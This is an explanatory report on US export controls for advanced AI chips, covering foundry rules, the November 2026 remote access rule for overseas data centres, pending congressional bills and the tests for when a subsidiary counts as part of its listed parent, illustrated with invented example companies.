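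A June 2025 copy of the list of approved packagers, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, has 22 names, including Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung.

### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly concerns data centres, which the next section covers, but it also tightened the foundry rule in two ways.

The first change removes step 4 for many designers. A designer can no longer rely on an attestation about transistors if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which together cover countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. The same applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. These designers must now be approved or authorised. BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use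 advanced chipmaking in third countries.

Selat, a hypothetical start-up in Singapore, designs a chip that reads road signs for cars. The chip is made on a 12-nanometre process and has 4 billion transistors. Until November, an approved packager could attest to the transistor count, and the foundry could then correctly treat the chip as harmless. That attestation no longer counts. Selat can't become authorised either, because Singapore is in neither country group A:1 nor A:5, so it has to get approval from BIS or rely on its foundry to get licences.

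The second change is a licence requirement that applies wherever the chip is sent. According to National Law Review, it covers advanced chips in the upper band whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. So the foundry would need a licence even to send Selat's chips to a carmaker in Germany.

This is also why Israeli designers had trouble at once. Suppose Tamarisk, another invented company, designs a data centre chip in Tel Aviv with 90 billion transistors and has TSMC make it for an American customer. The chip is in the upper band, but before November that hardly mattered, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025. Now TSMC needs a licence to send the chip anywhere unless Tamarisk is approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot be authorised,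 because Israel is outside A:1 and A:5, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A German or Taiwanese designer with the same chip could carry on as an authorised designer while BIS considered its application.

Group A:1 largely follows membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that Israel has not joined, so the distinction has little to do with how trustworthy Israeli designers are. Taiwan is also outside both groups, but the foundry rule names it separately. BIS could do the same for Israel, or approve Israeli firms one by one.

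Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC would halt some orders from Chinese designers at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtained US licences. The designers would mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held back shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause. Nobody has said how many shipments it involved.

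The presumption about 16-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, though some of the coverage presents it as new. The news in November was that many ordinary designers had lost the easiest way to avoid it.

### Memory and chipmaking machines

BIS added a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3A090.c, to the controls in December 2024. The entry covers memory that can move more than a set amount of data per second for each square millimetre of its area. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that BIS considered every HBM stack then in production to exceed that threshold. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies to the two Korean firms, as it does to TSMC.

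The rules for chipmaking machines combine technical specifications with a list of buyers. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced the Footnote 5 rule, which covers sales to buyers that BIS marks with that footnote on the Entity List. These are mainly Chinese firms and plants involved in advanced chipmaking. A foreign toolmaker needs a licence to sell them specified equipment if the equipment contains even one chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. The rule exempts equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and several other countries, most of which have their own controls.

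Rules that target particular plants let a company's older factories keep buying equipment for ordinary chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that the same December 2024 package created a licence exception for some less advanced plants, under strict conditions. This approach avoids cutting toolmakers off from the whole Chinese market, but it depends on machines staying where the seller delivered them. If a company runs an advanced plant next door to an old one, an exporter will struggle to know which one is using the machine.

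### Easier licences for some sales to China

Exporters need a licence for chips above the thresholds, and BIS decides whether to grant it. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to send advanced data centre chips to China. The rule it published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

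BIS seems to have drawn these limits around existing products. Nvidia's H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP, about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, is just inside the limit at about 20,900, while Nvidia's more advanced B200 is well outside it at about 36,000. The policy also applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which stops companies from designing new chips to fall just under the limit, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

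The seller must also certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders and that the exports won't take up foundry capacity needed to make chips for the United States. The chips must be shipped from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments sent directly from Taiwan, so chips made there must go to the United States for testing before they can go to China.

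The policy treats the same buyer differently depending on where the data centre is. A Chinese cloud company can get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai, where American officials can inspect very little, but faces a presumption of refusal for one in Kuala Lumpur.

The new policy led to far fewer sales than it allowed. Lau and colleagues report that the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba were part of a total of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, and that none of these had shipped by 11 May 2026. Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

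### What the industry objects to

Chip companies complain first about lost sales. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the licence requirement for its H20 chip had led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and had prevented another $2.5 billion of sales in one quarter. Its revenue that quarter was still about $44 billion, up 69 percent on the year before. Buyers elsewhere wanted its chips, so the controls slowed the company's growth without endangering it. A smaller firm that depended on Chinese customers would find such a loss harder to absorb.

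The companies also warn that foreign rivals will take their business. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers, complained in comments on the foundry rule (SIA, 2025) that other governments were negotiating trade deals to open markets for their own firms while the US government had negotiated none. The worry about China is that every order Nvidia loses there goes to Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips.

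Huawei can sell only as many chips as it can get made, and the controls on foundries, memory and chipmaking machines are meant to keep that number low. As long as they do, a ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China leaves Chinese developers with less computing power. If Chinese firms learn to make plenty of advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory themselves, the ban mostly gives Huawei a protected market. The disagreement over the ban is therefore largely about how quickly Chinese manufacturing will improve. Those who expect rapid progress have more reason to favour selling now, but they would have to explain why Nvidia's sales would slow that progress much when the Chinese government wants domestic chips anyway.

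The objection about small designers is harder to answer. BIS expected its extension of the approval deadline to bring in 20 more approved designers and require 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. A start-up can manage that, but the estimate leaves out the wait for a decision, during which the foundry may hold back the start-up's only product. One of Nikkei Asia's sources, quoted by Tom's Hardware, predicted that the November rule would "hit many emerging startups in many Asian nations". Nvidia and other large American designers are already on the approved list, so they don't face this wait.

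BIS can fairly answer that a foundry has no good way to tell a small designer from a shell company. A firm set up last year with one product and one customer might be Selat or a front for a Chinese company on the Entity List. But the transistor count still separates many harmless chips from dangerous ones. BIS could accept an attestation for a chip far below the limit, say under 10 billion transistors and without HBM, if its designer is based outside the D:5 countries and Macau. Selat could then keep selling its chip. A shell company could use the same route for small chips, so BIS would still have to watch for buyers who tried to combine large numbers of them.

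### Four bills and the defence act

Members of Congress want to write some of these controls into law and go further. They have tried to attach parts of four bills to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill, which usually passes.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875), in its updated form, would bar China for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. Officials could no longer change that policy as BIS did in January 2026.
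- The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would make exporters report chips that had gone astray. The duty would fall on the companies that already need licences. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.
- The MATCH Act (S. 4281 and H.R. 8170) deals with chipmaking machines. It would press allied governments to match American controls and extend US rules to their toolmakers if they did not, which could end the exemptions in the Footnote 5 rule.
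- The BLADE Act (S. 5252) also supplied language for the proposed amendments, though Lau and colleagues don't describe what it would add.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. House leaders of both parties have since supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. On 1 December lawmakers were still circulating drafts and had not added any of the four bills to the defence bill.

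## When does a cloud provider or data centre owner fall under the rules?

A data centre operator outside the United States needs an American licence to rent out advanced computing power equivalent to more than about 758 Nvidia H100 chips to a company headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country. BIS introduced this limit in its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to non-American operators in five countries, whoever their customers are. These controls mostly do not cover data centres inside the United States.

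### Buying a chip and renting one

In 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' purchases abroad to stop them from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). But a Chinese company could generally still rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy there, without anyone needing a licence.

A rented chip stays where it is while the customer sends data over the internet and gets a trained model back. For a developer in Hangzhou that mainly wants the finished model, renting abroad could be nearly as good as buying chips. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as outside its rules, a view it set out in a January 2009 opinion and reaffirmed in 2014.

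### Earlier attempts

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one machine) report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10^20 operations a second at a single site with fast internal networking, or about 101,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in roughly a month.

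In January 2024 Commerce proposed a customer identification rule for American cloud companies. It would have required them and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring regular reports from American developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The Biden administration left office without finishing either rule.

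The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, with limits on destination, volume and user. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States' closest partners could buy chips fairly freely, while Macau and the D:5 countries remained barred from buying them. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though operators that met strict security standards could apply for larger allowances.

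A quota limits how many chips a country has but does little to control who rents them. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers would have used as much of the quota as one serving Chinese developers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the agency's reasons, including the burden on industry and resentment among countries placed in the second tier. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

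### How the remote access rule works

BIS issued "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" without consulting the public first, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The agency said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

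The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It works as follows:

1. A firm exports advanced chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. The chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides or will provide access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together.
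3. The access is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
4. The firm has "knowledge" of this.
5. The firm then needs a licence. BIS decides each application case by case, and the usual exceptions to licence requirements don't apply.

Legally, BIS controls the delivery of the chips and not their rental, so it did not have to abandon its 2009 and 2014 opinions entirely. But it treats a change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. Suppose Merrow, an invented German company, lawfully bought 20,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers. Renting 1,000 of them to a Hangzhou developer in 2027 would "transfer" them to a new use and require an American licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points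 out that this rule binds whoever possesses the equipment, including firms that had no part in the original export.

An operator that was already serving such customers before the rule has until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence, and applying by then is not enough. This duty covers operators providing a "significant volume of compute power", which BIS did not define. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that the phrase means more than 12 million TPP.

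The legal basis for the deadline is less clear, because an operator that keeps serving the same customer has not changed the use of its chips. BIS warns that operators who continue without a licence may face future export restrictions. This could deter even a foreign operator with no property in the United States, since it will probably want to buy the next generation of chips.

### Knowing the customer's customer

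A chip seller usually can't see who is renting the chips it sold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that BIS deals with this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of a forbidden use. The seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether it looks for owners or controllers in Macau or the D:5 countries. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

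Suppose Merrow orders 5,000 new chips and tells the seller that its customer list is confidential. The seller must then get better information, apply for a licence or turn down the order, because it can't treat Merrow's answer as a lack of evidence and ship the chips. If it ships without a licence, it must also tell Merrow that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS's permission.

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the company that signs the rental contract. According to the official explanation published with the rule, they cover a data centre whose customer is outside the D:5 countries but trains or helps to train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to it. Merrow would therefore need to know what its customers do for their own customers. Its existing contracts probably don't entitle it to ask, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators may have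 to renegotiate theirs.

Operators also can't avoid the limit by splitting a rental between two of their own sites, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Sites count as linked, even if the connection is only digital, when their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier needs no licence if the customer uses the computing power exclusively for such a system and the supplier files a report with BIS. An online shop in China could therefore run its product rankings on thousands of chips in Singapore. If it added a chatbot that wrote product descriptions on the same chips, the exemption would no longer apply, because the definition excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Katten's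 *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found an apparent conflict between the official explanation, which gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, and the regulation itself, which exempts them. Katten advises firms to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Five countries where location is enough

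A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chip designers in these five countries also face tighter rules because of the diversion risk. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the licence requirement. A licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight.

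The licence requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Two data centres in Johor, one American and one Malaysian, could therefore have the same chips and customers, but only the Malaysian one's suppliers would need licences. The American one would still need permission under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 H100s to the Hangzhou developer.

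A rule based on location is easy for a seller to apply, but it covers many harmless buyers, such as a Malaysian university that wants chips for climate research. BIS can approve these cases one at a time, and it will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, which gives governments a reason to help. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

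### What 12 million TPP can do

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP, about 15,824, gives the limit of 758 chips. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 percent of their top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.78 × 10^6 seconds, they would perform:

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

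A training run of 10^26 operations in the same 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the limit of 758. With only 758 chips, it would take more than ten years. If BIS had wanted only to stop Chinese developers from renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, as the American state laws define it, it could have set the limit far higher.

The limit makes more sense as a barrier to models like DeepSeek-V3. At the assumed speed, 758 chips would need about four months for the 3.3 × 10^24 operations in V3's main training run. DeepSeek reported using some 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same TPP, which suggests that 758 chips would need about five months. A developer renting just under the limit could still train such a model, but slowly, and would have few chips left for experiments.

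Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The limit does little to stop those companies from adapting existing models, since 758 chips could complete a fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations in about four days. But the rule covers much more than training, because recommender systems are the only use it exempts. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to answer its users' questions is also over the limit.

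The limit also applies to capacity at any one time, not to total work. Renting 10,000 H100s for a day requires a licence and would provide about 3.4 × 10^23 operations. Renting 700 for a year would provide about 25 times as many operations without requiring a licence. A limit on total operations would match the danger more closely, but operators would have to keep a running count of each customer's use. Counting chips is easier, and a seller can do it before delivery.

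### An older test for smaller data centres

An operator below 12 million TPP may still fall under the rules through an older provision, section 744.23, which has no minimum size. It requires a licence to send advanced hardware "for" a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS maintained in the November rule that this requirement has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

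The table shows how the two tests apply to data centres outside the United States that rent H100s to a single Chinese developer.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to the developer | Aggregate TPP rented | More than half of capacity? | More than 12 million TPP? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 2.4 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No | No |
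| 20,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 237 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The small data centre in the first row needs a licence for 150 chips, while the large one in the second row can rent out nearly five times as many without a licence. The share test is meant to cover data centres built abroad for a Chinese company that can't buy the chips itself, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power the company gets.

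BIS claims that the provision always had this meaning, which also exposes firms to penalties for past deals. Many firms presumably relied on BIS's older opinions that renting out computing power was not an export. Holland & Knight quote BIS's advice that firms in violation should report themselves. Katten recommends seeing a lawyer first.

When an operator applies for a licence for a large rental under the new provision, BIS reviews the application case by case. For direct sales to companies headquartered in China, BIS generally presumes that it will refuse a licence, except for chips covered by its January 2026 policy. A Chinese developer with a subsidiary in Germany may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent 2,000 of the newest chips there than to buy them.

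### Four hard cases

The Hangzhou developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s in a Virginia data centre. The new provision covers data centres "anywhere in the world", but it applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers chips. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so moving chips from a Texas warehouse to Virginia doesn't trigger the provision. The developer can therefore probably rent the chips in Virginia without a licence, though renting them in Frankfurt would require one. It could also download the model it had trained, since BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights at the same time. Under the customer identification rule proposed in January 2024, the government would at least have learned who the developer was.

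This gap may be less worrying than the foreign one, because the government can subpoena an American cloud company's records and, with enough evidence, act against a particular customer. But the government first has to learn that the customer exists, and the cloud company has no general duty under the November rule to report the customer.

**One customer with several providers.** Now the developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies in Germany, Japan, Canada and Chile. It has 2,800 chips in total, or 44 million TPP, but each provider is under the limit. Sharing a customer doesn't by itself link the sites. The developer might link them by running one training job across all four, perhaps without any provider noticing, but the slow connections between distant sites would make this difficult. It could more easily give each site a separate job, such as testing new designs or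 generating training data. The government would need a central register of large rentals to detect that one customer was using all four sites.

In the reverse case, three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from Merrow, for a total of 14.2 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule also doesn't clearly settle whether Merrow must add separate customers together. Adding them makes little sense if the concern is one developer training a large model, but a provider that doesn't add them is taking a legal risk. BIS could resolve this with a sentence of guidance.

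Many data centre owners **supply only the building and power** to tenants who bring their own servers. Such a landlord doesn't possess the chips or give anyone access to them, so the tenant needs the licence. But US export rules forbid anyone to store or service controlled goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A landlord who learns that its tenant is renting 5,000 chips to the Hangzhou developer without a licence should stop helping. Katten also advises lenders to add export control checks before financing a data centre.

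**A developer that owns its cluster.** A Chinese-owned developer gains nothing by building its own data centre abroad, because its suppliers already need a licence to sell it the chips. A French developer that trains models on its own 2,000 H100s in France can usually buy them without a licence, but its position is unclear if it sells a model to a Chinese retailer. If it rented the chips from Merrow, the official explanation would cover the arrangement, because Merrow would be giving access to a customer that provides models to a D:5 company. That reasoning may not apply to a firm that owns its chips, because it has no separate data centre customer. There is no good security reason to treat a developer that owns its chips differently from one that rents them.

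It is equally unclear how to measure the computing power in such a case. Answering the retailer's questions might take ten chips, but training the model may have taken all 2,000. If publishing a model's weights also counts as "providing" it, any open-weight developer outside China could be providing models to every Chinese company that downloads them. BIS may not have intended this, and the developers affected can still raise the issue before the comment period closes.

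### The case for cloud providers as checkpoints

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make the general case for regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power. They say these providers can secure the models on their machines against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what customers report about their training runs, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them.

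The last role gives renting an advantage over selling. The US government can't easily disable an ordinary H100 after it reaches Hangzhou, but an operator in Frankfurt can end a customer's access in minutes. A government that banned rentals would lose this leverage, and the customer might look for smuggled chips instead. This is a fair argument for licensing rentals with conditions, as BIS can now do. But it depends on the provider being honest and competent, and an operator that earns most of its income from one Chinese customer has a strong incentive to ignore violations.

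**Privacy.** Cloud customers don't want a provider to read their data or code, and a provider that did so for the government would lose their trust. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can learn what they need from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. The number of chips, hours of use and general pattern of activity can show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used.

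This is a good answer for a rule that depends only on the amount and type of computing. The November rule also depends on who owns the customer and whom the customer serves, which a meter can't record. A German drug company that rents chips from Merrow might have to disclose a confidential project for a Chinese partner. To comply, Merrow has to learn about the drug company's business, though it doesn't need to read the company's data, and it has to accept much of what the company says without being able to check it.

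Katten recommends that providers screen customers and their owners, get written statements about how customers will use the chips, ban resale to restricted companies, reserve the right to audit and suspend customers, and track each customer group's total across linked sites. A large cloud company can spread the cost of these steps over thousands of customers. A small provider may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including a Singaporean start-up that wants eight chips and has one investor in Shanghai.

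BIS could reduce the burden by asking for much less information about small rentals. For example, it could accept a verified name and payment details for any customer renting under 1 million TPP, about 63 H100s. A restricted company would then need at least 13 front companies to exceed the limit through small rentals, and providers could look for payment accounts or administrators that these companies share. Few enough customers would rent more than 1 million TPP for providers to investigate each one properly.

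One objection to these rules is that customers can move to a provider the rules don't cover. This was a serious problem for the January 2024 customer identification proposal, which applied to American cloud companies and their resellers. A customer who disliked the checks could have moved to a European provider with the same Nvidia chips. The November rule is much harder to escape this way, because it applies to any foreign operator of those chips. A customer would have to find a provider that used Chinese chips, and Huawei can't make enough to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. The objection will become stronger if Chinese production grows. A provider in Thailand might then choose Huawei's chips partly to avoid questions about its customers.

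### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS based the new control on its power over chips. If it penalises a German operator for a change of tenant, the operator could argue in court that it transferred nothing, since the chips never left their racks. BIS can reply that its regulations have long counted a change of end use as an in-country transfer. The duty is harder to defend for operators with existing customers, because there may have been no change to count as a transfer.

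The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would remove much of this doubt. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS gets most of its powers, so that Commerce could control a foreigner's remote access to a controlled item as well as its export. Commerce could probably use that power for data centres in Virginia too, because chips in the United States are subject to American jurisdiction. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends.

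## When does a subsidiary count as part of its parent?

For most goods, US export rules currently treat a company on the Entity List and its subsidiary as separate buyers, so only sales to the listed company need the extra licence. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. Advanced AI chips are subject to a further test, based on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Laws on AI developers also count related companies, but they do so to add up a group's money.

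### Four tests

- The **named-entity test** covers only the company on the list, including branches that are legally part of it.
- The **50 percent ownership test** also covers a company if listed firms own at least half of it.
- The **control test** covers a company if someone else can decide what it does, whether through board seats, vetoes or contracts. The size of the shareholding doesn't settle the matter.
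- The **headquarters test** covers a company if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a named country. Neither has to be on a list.

BIS used a named-entity test until September 2025 and has returned to it during the suspension. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which contains the Affiliates Rule, says that under the old test a listed firm's branch in the same country counted as part of the firm, even if it traded under another name. A separately incorporated subsidiary did not count, nor did a listed Chinese firm's sales office in Malaysia, unless BIS listed it too or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the listed firm. BIS complained that listed firms could keep setting up new companies abroad and that it had to publish a new rule each time to list them.

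### The Affiliates Rule

BIS copied its ownership test from the Treasury, which has long applied one to people and companies under financial sanctions. A seller would apply it as follows:

1. Find out who owns the buyer, and who owns the owners.
2. Look for those owners on three lists: the Entity List, BIS's list of military end users, and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list.
3. Add together the stakes of all the listed owners. If the total is 50 percent or more, the rule covers the buyer.
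4. Treat any company covered in this way as if it were listed when looking at the companies that it owns in turn.
5. Apply the strictest licence terms that apply to any of the listed owners.

Even a very small stake can determine which restrictions a company faces. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, gives the example of a company owned 2 percent by a firm on the Entity List and 48 percent by one on the military list. The two stakes add up to 50 percent, so the company faces the stricter Entity List restrictions. This matters because BIS (2025) generally presumes it will refuse licences for listed parties. The rule also extends some controls on foreign-made goods. A foreign toolmaker that needs a licence to supply a Chinese chipmaker under the Footnote 5 rule could also need one to supply a plant that the chipmaker half owns.

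Sellers are strictly liable, so a company can break the rule without knowing who owns its customer, although BIS considers what the company knew when setting the penalty. If a seller knows that a listed firm has a stake in its customer but can't find out how large the stake is, the seller must apply for a licence unless an exception is available. The application must describe the search and explain why it failed. If BIS then finds that the stake is under 50 percent, it returns the application and notes that no licence is needed.

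The Affiliates Rule doesn't cover American companies, even those a listed firm wholly owns. A listed Chinese chip designer's Californian subsidiary wouldn't need a licence under this rule to buy testing equipment in San Jose, but it would still have to follow export rules before shipping the equipment to Shanghai. If BIS lists a subsidiary, the restrictions don't automatically extend to its parent or to other companies the parent owns, though BIS advises sellers to be careful with the parent.

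A foreign affiliate that poses little risk can ask for an exemption. The request goes to a committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to change an entry, so one department could block an exemption for a harmless joint venture.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed all these changes from 10 November 2025 and scheduled them to return automatically a year later. The United States had agreed to the suspension in a trade truce with China, according to Mondaq (2026). On 9 November 2026, BIS postponed the rule's return to 10 January 2027. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the agency did not consider public comments on the rule before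 extending the suspension. BIS had asked in 2025 whether 50 percent was too high and has not yet responded to the answers.

### Who owns whom

The table applies the tests to four buyers. Hanlu and Xiyun are invented Chinese companies on the Entity List. The control column shows whether a listed firm controls the buyer.

| Buyer | Named-entity | 50 percent ownership | Control | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
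| Portuguese firm: Hanlu owns 30 percent, Xiyun 20 percent, and local founders own the rest and run it | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Last firm in a chain: Hanlu owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the buyer | No | Yes | Depends on the other owners | Unclear |
| Portuguese firm: Hanlu owns 49 percent and appoints most of the board | No | No | Yes | Yes, if control makes Hanlu its parent |
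| Singaporean firm: an unlisted Chinese parent owns all of it | No | No | No | Yes |

Hanlu and Xiyun together own exactly half of the first Portuguese firm, which is enough to meet the ownership test. The firm meets the test even if Hanlu and Xiyun are rivals who vote against each other and the founders make every decision.

The last firm in the chain is covered even though Hanlu's economic share of it is only 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). Hanlu owns half of the holding company, so the holding company counts as listed, and it in turn owns half of the firm. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) calls this the "light switch" principle, because each company in the chain either counts as listed or doesn't.

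The same method can miss a much larger share. In Davis Polk's example, a listed firm owns 49 percent of company B and 40 percent of company C, and B owns another 60 percent of C. The listed firm's economic share of C is

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 ≈ 69 percent

but the Treasury would not cover C. B is below 50 percent, so its stake in C doesn't count, and the remaining 40 percent is too small. Davis Polk expects BIS to follow the Treasury here, although BIS has not expressly said so. The method looks odd when measured by profits, but there is a reason for it. A firm with 51 percent of a company that has 51 percent of another can usually control both, even though it gets only about 26 percent of the second company's profits.

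BIS has confirmed that the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership, not control, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains. Hanlu could therefore own 49 percent of the second Portuguese firm and run it without bringing it under the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that a significant minority stake or a shared board member is still a warning sign that calls for further checks by the seller. Officials could also add the firm to the Entity List by name if they knew about it.

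The ownership test does not cover the Singaporean firm, because it has no listed owner, but the headquarters test does, because its ultimate parent is in China. Since November 2026, most buyers in Singapore have needed a licence for advanced chips because of their location, so the headquarters test makes more difference for a sister company in Germany, which could otherwise buy the chips without a licence.

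The headquarters test applies only to advanced chips and the servers and other equipment that contain them. The Singaporean firm can buy many of the less advanced American goods without a licence, while an Entity List entry can restrict almost anything covered by US export rules, even an ordinary laptop. Because BIS still enforces the headquarters test, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for chipmaking equipment and parts, or for joint ventures with no Chinese parent.

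### What each test costs to check

An exporter can check names in the Consolidated Screening List, a free government search tool that combines several lists. If a seller has 1,000 foreign customers and each search takes a minute, checking them all takes about 17 hours. Tracing their owners, at two hours per customer, would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one employee. These times are invented, but BIS accepts that complying with the Affiliates Rule can take more time than searching for names.

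BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would be 245 licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 120 hours for all exporters together. This covers filling in the forms but not the research needed to find out whether one is required, which is most of the burden.

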